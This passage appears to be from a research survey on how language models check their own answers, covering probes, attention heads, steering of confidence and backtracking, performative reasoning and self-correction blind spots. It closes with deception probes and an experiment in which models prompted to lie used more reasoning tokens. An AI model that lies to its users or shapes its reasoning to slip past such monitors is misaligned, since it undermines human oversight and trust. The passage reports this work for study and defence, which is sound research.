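A check that only compares the calculated result with the final answer should miss an error that appears in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." As expected, Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only 12.4% of such cases correctly, usually calling the faulty solution valid, and the other three models also did poorly. The researchers then copied the activity of six consistency heads from a solution in which the two numbers differed, which was enough to change many of the verdicts.

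All four models could still do the sum, predicting the right result every time when the text stopped after "5 + 8 =". But probes could detect the correct result only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already made the comparison using the number written in the text.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22 at the result's first digit and added it at layer 1 of the second digit. Qwen's accuracy improved by around 81% on the repeated errors and did not fall markedly on the other errors. Writing out "5 + 8 = 13" before the verdict might help for the same reason, since the correct result could then be available to the early layers as text.

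The models worked out the correct sum, but their verdict hardly depended on it. A measure of effort based on processing within the layers would make the check look more thorough than it was if it counted that work. All four models have fewer than four billion parameters, and the sums involved only single digits, so larger models may check differently.

### Turning off three heads

Reasoning models often check several attempts before they answer. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using a model they had trained only to play CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model learned to write one attempt per line and end each with a verdict, as in "40 + 14 - 20 = 34 (not 28)" or "40 * 14 / 20 = 28 (this works)". This fixed format let the researchers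 read the hidden state just before each verdict.

Probes there predicted whether the attempt had succeeded, usually with above 90% accuracy after the first few layers. In the later layers, Lee and colleagues found MLP weights that promoted words such as "success" and "failed". Switching off the "success" weights made "this works" less likely, but it usually remained the model's most likely output.

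Attention heads mattered more. The researchers identified 33 heads, out of 576, that attended to the target number when an attempt was correct. On 300 problems the model had solved, they then turned heads off each time it was about to write a verdict. With all 33 off, or just three of them, the model nearly always marked correct solutions as "not" and went on generating attempts. As a control, the researchers turned off the same number of random heads.

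Lee and colleagues describe this as disabling self-verification, but the intervention could have removed the comparison with the target, the positive result of that comparison, or the model's ability to stop.

The model probably kept its ability to stop, because the heads were off only while it was choosing its verdict, and stopping comes afterward. A model that has written "not" normally tries again, so a false "not" after each attempt should lead to endless attempts. Researchers could test this by turning the heads off, writing "(this works)" into the text by hand, and seeing whether the model finishes.

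It is harder to tell whether turning off the heads prevented the comparison or only suppressed its result. The heads carry information about the target, and without them most of the "success" weights became nearly inactive. The model's internal predictions then closely resembled those after a wrong attempt. The simplest explanation is that the comparison failed for lack of a target, and that the model writes "not" when it detects no match. But Lee and colleagues could also make the model declare success on a wrong attempt by steering along the probe's direction, so its verdict can change without a new comparison. Turning off the heads might likewise have suppressed the result of a comparison made elsewhere. Probing other layers and tokens for a match while the heads are off could help settle this.

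Under any of these explanations, the model produces more tokens when its check breaks, so someone who monitored only length might mistake the broken check for a careful one.

The result was less clear-cut in a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Lee and colleagues turned off 351 of its 1,920 heads while it played the same game. It usually marked the correct solution as wrong at first, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The larger model evidently had another way to reach the right verdict (the next section discusses repeated checks like this). CountDown also puts the target in the prompt, whereas a model has to check most facts against what it learned in training.

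### From judgment to verdict

A change of instructions can change a model's verdict without changing its judgment. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues at KAIST kept the question and candidate answer fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

A readout trained on the first question can fail on the second because of the same aliasing problem. "Yes" always means correct in the training data, so the readout can pick up the model's preparation to say "Yes" along with its judgment.

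To find the part that belongs to the wording, Jang and colleagues took the hidden state of each input i under two instructions, a and b, and subtracted:

difference = hᵢ(a) − hᵢ(b).

They centered these differences and extracted the main directions along which they varied. Those directions, written as the columns of a matrix E, span the *expression subspace*. The last step removes the part of the readout w that lies in this subspace:

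isolated readout = (I − EEᵀ)w,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how this works. Let the first number hold the judgment and the second the planned word:

| Candidate answer | "Correct?" | "Incorrect?" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (0, 4) |
| Incorrect | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (0, −4) |

Under the ordinary question, the average states differ along w = (1, 2). A readout along w scores the correct answer 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the incorrect one −5. Under the negated question, the same readout scores the correct answer 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and the incorrect one 3, so it ranks the incorrect answer higher.

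The paired differences vary only in the second dimension, so E = (0, 1)ᵀ. Multiplying w by I − EEᵀ sets its second number to zero and leaves (1, 0). The isolated readout gives 1 to the correct answer and −1 to the incorrect one under both questions. Training w required knowing which answer was correct, but finding E did not.

In the real models, the subspace typically had about eight dimensions and contained roughly half of the readout's squared length. Jang and colleagues tested the method on correctness, on whether one statement follows from another (entailment), and on whether a response is safe. They left each task's own negated question out when estimating E for that task, and used negated questions from other tasks instead. The AUROCs under negation were:

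| Task | Model's verdict | Original readout | Isolated readout | Readout trained on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The correctness figures are averages over four models and several datasets, and individual cases could be more extreme. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the original readout fell to 0.174, close to the complete reversal in the example, and isolation raised it to 0.829.

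The interference appeared late in the model. Halfway through the layers, the original readout scored about the same under the ordinary correctness question (0.786) and the negated one (0.783). Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 under the ordinary question but only 0.632 under the negated one. A monitor might therefore avoid part of the problem by reading a middle layer, though it would lose some accuracy on the ordinary question.

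These scores compare the readout with the true labels, so they don't show whether the readout follows the model's own opinion. Jang and colleagues therefore trained another readout on the model's verdicts on the ordinary question. They applied the isolated version to the negated question and looked only at cases where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other. The readout still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. Apparently, the model's internal assessment stayed the same, but the model failed to express it consistently.

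Controls support the method. Removing a random subspace of the same size didn't repair the readout, and neither did removing the directions that best identified the instruction. However, a readout trained on labeled examples from two response formats did nearly as well under negation, scoring 0.794 for correctness. The expression subspace's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels for a second format.

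Jang and colleagues removed the subspace from the readout but didn't change the model, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the isolated judgment to produce its verdict.

### Judgments that never reach the answer

A model can also give wrong verdicts simply because it gives the same answer every time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single edit made each of the others invalid. The model answered "YES" to all of them. A probe on its hidden states nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

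Most of this hidden information had reached the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES" to get a margin that should be higher for valid conclusions. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. But the model outputs "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero in all 1,200 cases. If a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one 2.5, the margins would rank them correctly, but the model would still output "YES" for both. Raising the threshold to about 2.93 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

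This repair works only if the model ranks the cases correctly. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter version to answer with arbitrary letters, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering, a nearly reversed ranking that no threshold can fix. Negated questions caused a milder form of the same problem in Jang and colleagues' study, where the models' verdict scores ranked the cases poorly.

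A high probe score also doesn't prove that the model checked the premises. A probe still scored 0.817 when the premises were removed from the input, apparently by detecting how plausible the conclusion sounded. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model checked them.

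In another task, the model read a series of moves on a grid and had to verify the final position. It again answered "YES" every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both near chance. A model that always answers "YES" can therefore have a good internal judgment or almost none.

More effort raised accuracy further than a new threshold could. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on the logic task to 81.4%, mainly by centering the margins on zero. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. The best threshold on the original margins gave only about 81%, so the written reasoning probably improved the model's judgment as well as how it expressed that judgment, though Villuri and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

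### Changing the reasoning setting

Many commercial models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, varied this setting while keeping the material under review fixed. In a draft-verify-revise system, one model writes a draft, another criticizes it, and a third decides what to change. Ekekezie wrote the draft and the criticism in advance and tested only whether the third model could tell if the criticism was right.

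In one scenario, a patient's dose has gone from 15 mg to 20 mg, and an assistant proposes 25 mg. The instructions require it to name the previous dose, to return to if side effects occur. The right fallback is 20 mg, the dose in effect before the proposed change. But the patient's record also has a field labeled "Previous Dose", which contains 15 mg. Each of ten scenarios had three versions, and every model judged each version 20 times at each setting. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 scored as follows:

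| Draft | Criticism | Right verdict on the criticism | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (20 mg) | Wrongly objects | Incorrect | 0% |
| Wrong (15 mg) | Objects and explains why | Correct | 42.5% |
| Wrong (15 mg) | Objects without a clear explanation | Correct | 20.0% |

The model scored 0% on correct drafts and 31.25% on wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.156. That is far below chance, so the model wasn't answering at random. It tended to favor whichever dose matched the label. At its highest reasoning setting, the same model scored 0.942 on the same items.

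That score also shows that extra effort made GPT-5.2 better at telling correct drafts from wrong ones, not just more critical or more agreeable. To average 0.942, it must have scored at least 88% on both correct and wrong drafts. Its acceptance of the criticism therefore fell from 100% to at most 12% when the draft was correct, and rose from 31% to at least 88% when the draft was wrong. Over all the trials, acceptance rose only from 54% to between 59% and 71%, so tracking that rate alone would have missed most of the improvement.

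More reasoning did not help every model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort and 0.941 at high effort. In three cases, a model's score fell when its effort setting was raised, although none of the declines was statistically significant. Models also varied in how much reasoning they needed for a given score. At its highest setting, GPT-5.2 averaged about 7,700 reasoning tokens per trial, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.894 with about 1,100.

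Ekekezie had another model examine the explanations given for wrong verdicts. When the criticism had spelled out the right interpretation, all 178 explanations mentioned it, but 176 still based the verdict on the field label. Since the models had already considered that interpretation, a longer check would help only if it changed how much weight they gave it.

The scenarios can't show exactly what the extra reasoning improved, because in all ten the right fallback was also the value in a field labeled "Current". A model could get every item right by matching the draft to that field, without working out what "previous" meant. With more effort, GPT-5.2 may have reasoned about the order of events, or it may only have consulted a different label. Scenarios where the right value appears under neither label could distinguish these explanations.

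## Self-evaluation and the decision to check again

Developers can set how much a model reasons, but within that setting the model's own processing determines when it stops. A model that has just written "so the answer is 408" might submit it, or it might write "Wait" and redo the multiplication. If that choice depends on how confident the model is in 408, then what one check concludes helps determine how much more the model checks.

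### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call assessing one's own thinking *monitoring* and acting on that assessment *control*. A student who notices that she hasn't understood a chapter is monitoring, and rereading it for that reason is control. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as parts of a loop in which self-assessment guides what happens next. For a language model, confidence in an answer belongs to monitoring, and the choice between submitting the answer and reopening it belongs to control. Confidence is therefore a kind of judgment, while a decision to check again adds to the checking effort.

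Nelson and Narens, who set out this framework in 1990, argued that monitoring and control do not always match. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models for such mismatches. After each answer on five sets of tasks, the model had to keep the answer or withdraw it. Cacioli subtracted the percentage of right answers withdrawn from the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn, so a model that withdrew every wrong answer and no right ones would score 100 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39.4 points. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even though it got every question right on four of the five sets.

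Cacioli interprets the behavior of models that keep everything as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model with no information about its mistakes would also keep everything. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell poor monitoring from unused monitoring. Some scores also rest on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0 points on a task where it got only two of 88 questions wrong.

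### One answer, proposed many times

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, did this with three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. The models answered questions from five sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers marked every *proposal*, a sentence in which the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop.

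About 87% of the runs contained only one distinct answer, yet the runs averaged about eight proposals. That average includes the runs in which the model changed its answer, which tend to contain many more proposals. Runs with only one distinct answer averaged 8.6 proposals in Olmo, 6.0 in Qwen and 4.7 in the distilled model.

The next word after a proposal was a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" in 52 to 62% of cases when another proposal followed in the same run, and in less than 2% when none did. The probability of a backtracking word is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the model is about to check again, although it doesn't show how long the new check will be.

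To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence after each proposal, "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and averaged the digits according to the probability the model gave each one. They then computed two directions from hidden states:

confidence direction = average after high stated confidence − average after low stated confidence,

commitment direction = average at final proposals − average at earlier proposals.

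The hidden states for the confidence direction came from the last token of the inserted sentence, and those for the commitment direction came from the last token of the proposal. Confidence directions computed from different question sets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Changing the scale to 1 to 100, or to "low", "medium" and "high", made little difference to how the proposals ranked.

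### Steering confidence and commitment

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had already found separate directions for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty in smaller distilled models. They tested how well each one changed the behavior it came from. Cheng and colleagues also tested each direction on the other's target. The results for Qwen 3 on 500 proposals, about half of them final, include two control directions that the next subsection explains:

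| Direction | Backtracking probability: subtracted | Added | Stated confidence (0–9): subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | +0.399 | −0.242 | −0.627 | +0.595 |
| Confidence | +0.423 | −0.222 | −3.284 | +1.002 |
| Confidence, positions matched | +0.396 | −0.165 | −1.917 | +0.816 |
| Backtracking probability | +0.681 | −0.273 | −0.245 | +0.481 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking as much as the commitment direction did, even though it was built without backtracking labels. But switching from subtracting the commitment direction to adding it changed stated confidence by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for the confidence direction.

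The transfer isn't strictly one-way, however. Adding the commitment direction raised confidence by 59% as much as adding the confidence direction did. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scale's upper limit, since an answer already rated 8 can't rise by more than one point. That explains part of the result, but among the third of proposals with the lowest initial confidence, which had plenty of room to rise, the commitment direction still raised Qwen's rating by 1.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the confidence direction. The asymmetry was clearer in the distilled model, where the increases were 0.4 and 1.9.

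### Separate quantities, a cause or a shared component

Steering confidence clearly changed backtracking, which would not happen if confidence and the tendency to check again were separate. Their directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 in the layers where the confidence direction worked best, but that is weak evidence that the two are separate.

The results fit better with confidence being one cause of the decision to stop. If it is, changing confidence should change the decision, but changing the decision directly should leave confidence mostly as it was. When Cheng and colleagues translated the directions into words, Olmo's confidence direction ran from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless". Its commitment direction ran from "However" to the start of the tag that closes the reasoning, which suggests that it represents something closer to the output.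 In Olmo, the best layer for changing backtracking was also much earlier for confidence (layer 23) than for commitment (layer 43). The gap was only four layers in Qwen, and the distilled model had none.

Alternatively, the confidence direction might mix confidence with a general readiness to finish. Models tend to state higher confidence later in a run, so the high-confidence group contains more late proposals. Such a mixture could steer both confidence and backtracking, while a purer commitment direction steered only backtracking.

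Cheng and colleagues addressed this with the position-matched direction in the table. They rebuilt the confidence direction so that both groups had the same number of first proposals, final proposals, and proposals from the earlier and later parts of the run. Matching the final proposals also balances the groups on commitment, as recommended in the section on how to test for separation. Across the three models, the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking. The other control, a direction built from high and low backtracking probabilities, steered backtracking best but had little effect on confidence. Together these results make a simple mixture unlikely, although the two confidence groups could still differ in other ways, such as question difficulty.

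Steering shows that confidence can influence the decision, but not how much it normally does. Without steering, the correlation between stated confidence and stopping within runs was only 0.22, though the maximum possible was 0.57 because most proposals aren't final. In the distilled model, the hidden-state reading along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether a proposal was the last, even though steering along that direction strongly changed backtracking. Models also sometimes stop without much confidence, writing that they have spent long enough on a problem and will go with an answer. Confidence is probably one of several influences on when a model stops.

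Steering had a large effect on effort when it continued through the rest of the run. Starting from proposals that hadn't been the last, steering Qwen toward confidence shortened the remaining text by an average of 618 tokens and removed about two further proposals. Steering it away from confidence added 2,183 tokens and almost five proposals. The final answers hardly changed. About 12 of every 500 switched between right and wrong in the first case and about 18 in the second, compared with 10 when the researchers only resampled the continuation. But this steering doesn't control effort alone, because it works by changing something close to the model's judgment of its answer.

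Steering toward confidence from the first token shortened responses by 8 to 20% but lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points on average. Delaying the steering until after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because early confidence suppresses backtracking at steps that shape the rest of the solution.

### Checks that confirm the first answer

If changing the amount of re-checking barely affects a model's answers, most of the re-checking may not be correcting anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters* on eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 runs per model. They used a language model to find each candidate answer in a run and called the text between two successive candidates a *reflection*.

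More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or moved from one correct form of it to another, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Because these percentages count reflections, a run that corrects its first answer and then confirms the new one six times adds one correction and six confirmations. The 2% figure therefore understates how many runs end up corrected. The gain in accuracy is the better measure of that, but it was also small. The text after the first candidate answer took between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

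Re-checking also seems poorly matched to need. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easier problem sets and less on harder ones. The data from Cheng and colleagues only partly agree. Dividing their proposal counts by their run counts gives 7.0 proposals per run for the distilled model on school-level word problems and 5.3 on competition problems, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding. But Qwen and Olmo made slightly more proposals per run on the competition problems, with Qwen rising from 7.7 to 8.9 and Olmo from 9.9 to 10.4. The studies identified candidate answers differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

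Training a model on runs with more re-checking raises its score, mainly by improving its first answers. Kang and colleagues cut correct runs after the first, second and later candidate answers, up to the sixth, and trained two ordinary chat models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later corrections for 0.3. The extra reflections may have shown the models several ways to approach the same problem.

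Some unnecessary checks are visible in the output probabilities. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* that models usually gave the opening word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection merely affirmed earlier work. Blocking "Wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4 to 18.7% with nearly the same accuracy. At these points the model was close to continuing without a check, and whether it wrote "Wait" was partly chance. A count of backtracking words would treat such a check the same as one the model was almost certain to make.

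### Reasoning theater

A model may have its final answer available internally long before the text gives it. Settling depth concerns the layers, whereas Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early in the chain of thought the final answer could be read. They used three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. In the first, a probe used the hidden states of all the tokens so far to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. In the second, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. In the third, another language model read the partial text and reported the answer if the text had indicated one.

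On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were fairly accurate from the start, while the text reader identified the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved, using a measure that is zero when the rates are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the measure was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

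The probe's early accuracy also depended on model size. On the recall questions, it was highly accurate almost immediately in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but started near chance in a distilled version with 1.5 billion. Results were similar for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A larger model probably knows more of the answers before it reasons, so it needs less of its reasoning text to reach them.

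The researchers call reasoning *performative* when the model is internally confident but keeps writing as though it were still working out the answer. In one example about the phrase "New World Order", the probe assigned the final answer a probability above 90% from the start, but the model still went through all four options three times.

But an early answer doesn't prove that the later checking had no effect. In another example, about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% before the model identified that the question concerned a newer version and changed its answer. Stopping at 90% would have kept the wrong answer. On average, though, stopping at high confidence reduced accuracy only slightly, because the probe's confidence was well calibrated. On the recall questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

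Backtracking was also partly related to uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues separated runs in which the probe stayed at or above 90% from the rest. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations together made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident runs and 4.5% in the others. The difference is real, but it doesn't support the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in runs with large shifts in belief. The timing of reconsiderations was also inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1, they tended to follow a change in the probe's reading on the recall questions but not on the science questions. In gpt-oss-120b, they tended to come before a change.

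### When a confirming check is worth making

A check can be useful without changing the answer. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has better reason to trust it, even though the second addition changed nothing. How much better depends on whether the second attempt would have exposed a mistake:

chance right after confirmation = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the chance that the answer was right beforehand, a is the share of right answers that the check confirms, and b is the share of wrong answers that it confirms. Suppose p is 0.8. A second method that confirms 95% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones raises the chance to 0.97. If the model merely repeats its earlier working, it confirms everything, so a and b are both 1 and the chance stays at 0.8. The two checks could have the same length and the same outcome.

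Whether a confirmation is useful therefore depends on b, the rate at which the check approves wrong answers. The small models that compared two written numbers without redoing the sum had a very high b when both numbers contained the same error.

Cheng and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how likely an answer is to be right if it survives further checking in long reasoning. They selected proposals on questions where a model's runs reached both right and wrong answers, then let the model continue without steering. Qwen ended with a right answer after 88% of right proposals and kept the same answer after 77% of wrong ones. If half the proposals were right, a surviving answer would have about a 53% chance of being right, compared with 54% for Olmo and 56% for the distilled model. Further checking therefore gave little reason to trust an answer more on these questions. However, these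 are the hardest cases for self-checking, because the selection left out questions that the model always gets right.

If confidence is justified, it should also rise more in runs that end with a right answer. Averaged over the models, the within-run correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.26 when the final answer was right and 0.13 when it was wrong. Much of this difference comes from the distilled model, where the correlations were 0.33 and 0.08. In Qwen they were 0.27 and 0.25, so its confidence rose toward the end about as reliably when the final answer was wrong as when it was right, which is what empty repetition would produce.

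To test a model's checking directly, researchers could replace its answer with a plausible wrong one partway through its reasoning, measure how often the next check approves it, and compare that with the approval rate for right answers. They could also record whether the check used a new method or restated the old one. Counting tokens or confirmations is not a substitute for these measurements.

### Does stated confidence reflect self-knowledge?

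A model's confidence could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones without containing anything specific to that model. All models tend to get hard questions wrong, so a general sense of difficulty would be enough. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate this general sense from a model's knowledge of its own abilities. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and compared the replies with the models' actual results.

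On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models on questions where only one expressed confidence. If confidence reflected self-knowledge, the confident model should have done better on those questions. It did only slightly better, and that advantage disappeared after they adjusted for one model being better overall. A model's stated confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

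Mathematics looked like an exception until Moran and Whiting read the models' reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often tried to solve it first. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. This matters for measuring a check because asking a model about its confidence can make it do more work, and the confidence it reports then depends on how much work it did.

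This doesn't rule out knowledge about a particular answer. Moran and Whiting asked models for a yes or no about the question, usually before any attempt, while Cacioli asked about an answer the model had just given, as did Cheng and colleagues. Cacioli's models might have been responding to general difficulty, since they would make more mistakes on hard questions and also withdraw more of those answers. Moran and Whiting mention earlier work in which models, after further training, predicted their own behavior better than outside observers did. Liu, Gani and colleagues describe the wider literature as divided.

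A model's stated confidence may also leave out information the model has. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no answer. In Cheng and colleagues' data, among runs that ended with wrong answers, stated confidence had almost no correlation with stopping (0.09 in Olmo and −0.03 in Qwen), while the reading along the confidence direction had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. That reading carried information about what the model would do next, but this doesn't show that the model had detected the wrong answer.

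### Errors in the model's own text

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct a mistake but doesn't use it on its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's turn. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the claim appeared as its own answer.

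Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's rate of right answers when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's. A model whose rate fell from 80% to 28% would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on test sets ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own text.

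The errors were planted, so the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models overlook mistakes they make naturally. To study natural mistakes, Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, because a model may also overlook an error it could recognize in a user's message.

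Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" supplied no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to find the right answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large reasoning datasets, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them mathematical, reduced its blind spot on the mathematics tests by 76%.

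Evidence from hidden states suggests that a correction can be triggered in more than one way. Tsui computed a direction from the difference between a model's hidden states when an error was in its own text and when it was in the user's. Steering toward the user side made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own text. Adding "Wait" moved the hidden states along this direction by less than a tenth of the smallest effective steering strength that Tsui reports, so it must work mainly in some other way.

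We know more about how well "Wait" works than about what it changes. It might make the model run a check it would otherwise have skipped, without biasing what the check concludes. But in the text models learn from, "Wait" often comes just before someone admits a mistake, so it might also push the model toward concluding that the answer is wrong. Every item in Tsui's test contained an error, so either effect would raise the score. When Lin and colleagues added "Wait" to a reasoning model's ordinary answers, which included both right and wrong ones, accuracy didn't improve. Researchers could tell the two effects apart by adding the word to equal numbers of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each the model changes.

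## Deception and what its detectors read

A model that says the capital of Australia is "Sydney" may be mistaken or lying, and the output is the same either way. If lying takes more processing than answering honestly, an effort signal could help distinguish a lie from a mistake without anyone reading the model's reasoning. Researchers train a *deception probe* to recognize lies from the model's hidden states, but the probe may respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as extra effort.

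### Why lying should take more effort

The argument comes from research on people, where *cognitive load* means the demand that a task places on reasoning and short-term memory. Applied to a language model, it has five premises:

1. To lie, the model has to find the true answer, because it can't reliably avoid an answer it hasn't identified.
2. It has to hold that answer back, even though it would normally give it.
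3. It has to choose a falsehood instead, perhaps a believable one.
4. An honest answer requires only the first of these steps, so a lie takes more processing.
5. The extra processing shows up in something measurable, such as response time in people or reasoning tokens in a model.

If all five hold, lies should take longer than honest answers to the same questions. But a hard question also lengthens an honest answer, so length alone wouldn't show that an answer is a lie.

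*Lying takes time*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 114 studies by Suchotzki and colleagues, found that people took about one standard deviation longer to lie than to answer truthfully. The effect was smaller, though still large, when researchers told participants to avoid detection. A separate analysis of 17 studies found that people could use countermeasures against such tests.

The human evidence also leaves out parts of ordinary lying. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs*, a study of offenders, attributes the mental effort of lying to the truth coming to mind, deciding to lie, constructing the lie and trying to act sincere. Its participants lied on instruction and had nobody to convince, so they didn't have to decide to lie or act sincere. They were still much slower and made nearly twice as many errors when lying. The experiment in *Telling Lies* likewise had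 no listener to fool and no incentive to lie.

The extra effort that lying takes may also vary. *When deception becomes easy* describes theories in which lying is, in some contexts, no harder than telling the truth. *Learning to Lie* discusses whether practice reduces the effort, as it might for a suspect who has rehearsed a story. A model that has learned to lie during training might also need less effort to do it.

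### The reasoning-token experiment

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on three reasoning models. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some asked the model to apply a stated rule to a case, some asked what is generally true (such as how most people define fraud), and some asked what a person should do.

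A system prompt told each model to play one of three roles: a truth-teller, who always says what is true; a liar, who always says what is false; or a "bullshitter", who says something without regard for whether it is true. The user's message then asked the model to think carefully, step by step, and answer with a single letter. The final data covered 11 to 20 passes through all the questions for each model. Truth-tellers were right at least 99.9% of the time, and liars gave false answers 96 to 98% of the time. Morales and colleagues left out the few answers that didn't fit these two roles.

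| Model | Tokens for truth, compared with lies | Tokens for truth, compared with indifference | Correct answers under indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

These percentages compare geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long responses. The figure for Gemma understates the difference because it covers only responses with some reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of its responses as a truth-teller and 5.8% as a liar. Counting those responses as zero tokens would put its truthful average roughly a third below its lying average.

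Gemma's lies took 22.7% more tokens than its truthful answers on the rule-based questions, but there was no clear difference on questions about what is generally true. In gpt-oss-120b, lies took about twice as many tokens as truthful answers on both moral and non-moral questions.

Some of the reasoning texts follow the premises closely. In one, gpt-oss-120b identified D as correct, ruled it out because a liar must say something false, noted that A, B and C would all work, and chose A. These are selected examples, and Morales and colleagues did not count how often each step occurred. The format may also lengthen the reasoning. Four options give a liar three falsehoods to choose from, compared with one for a yes-or-no question, and some transcripts compared the three at length.

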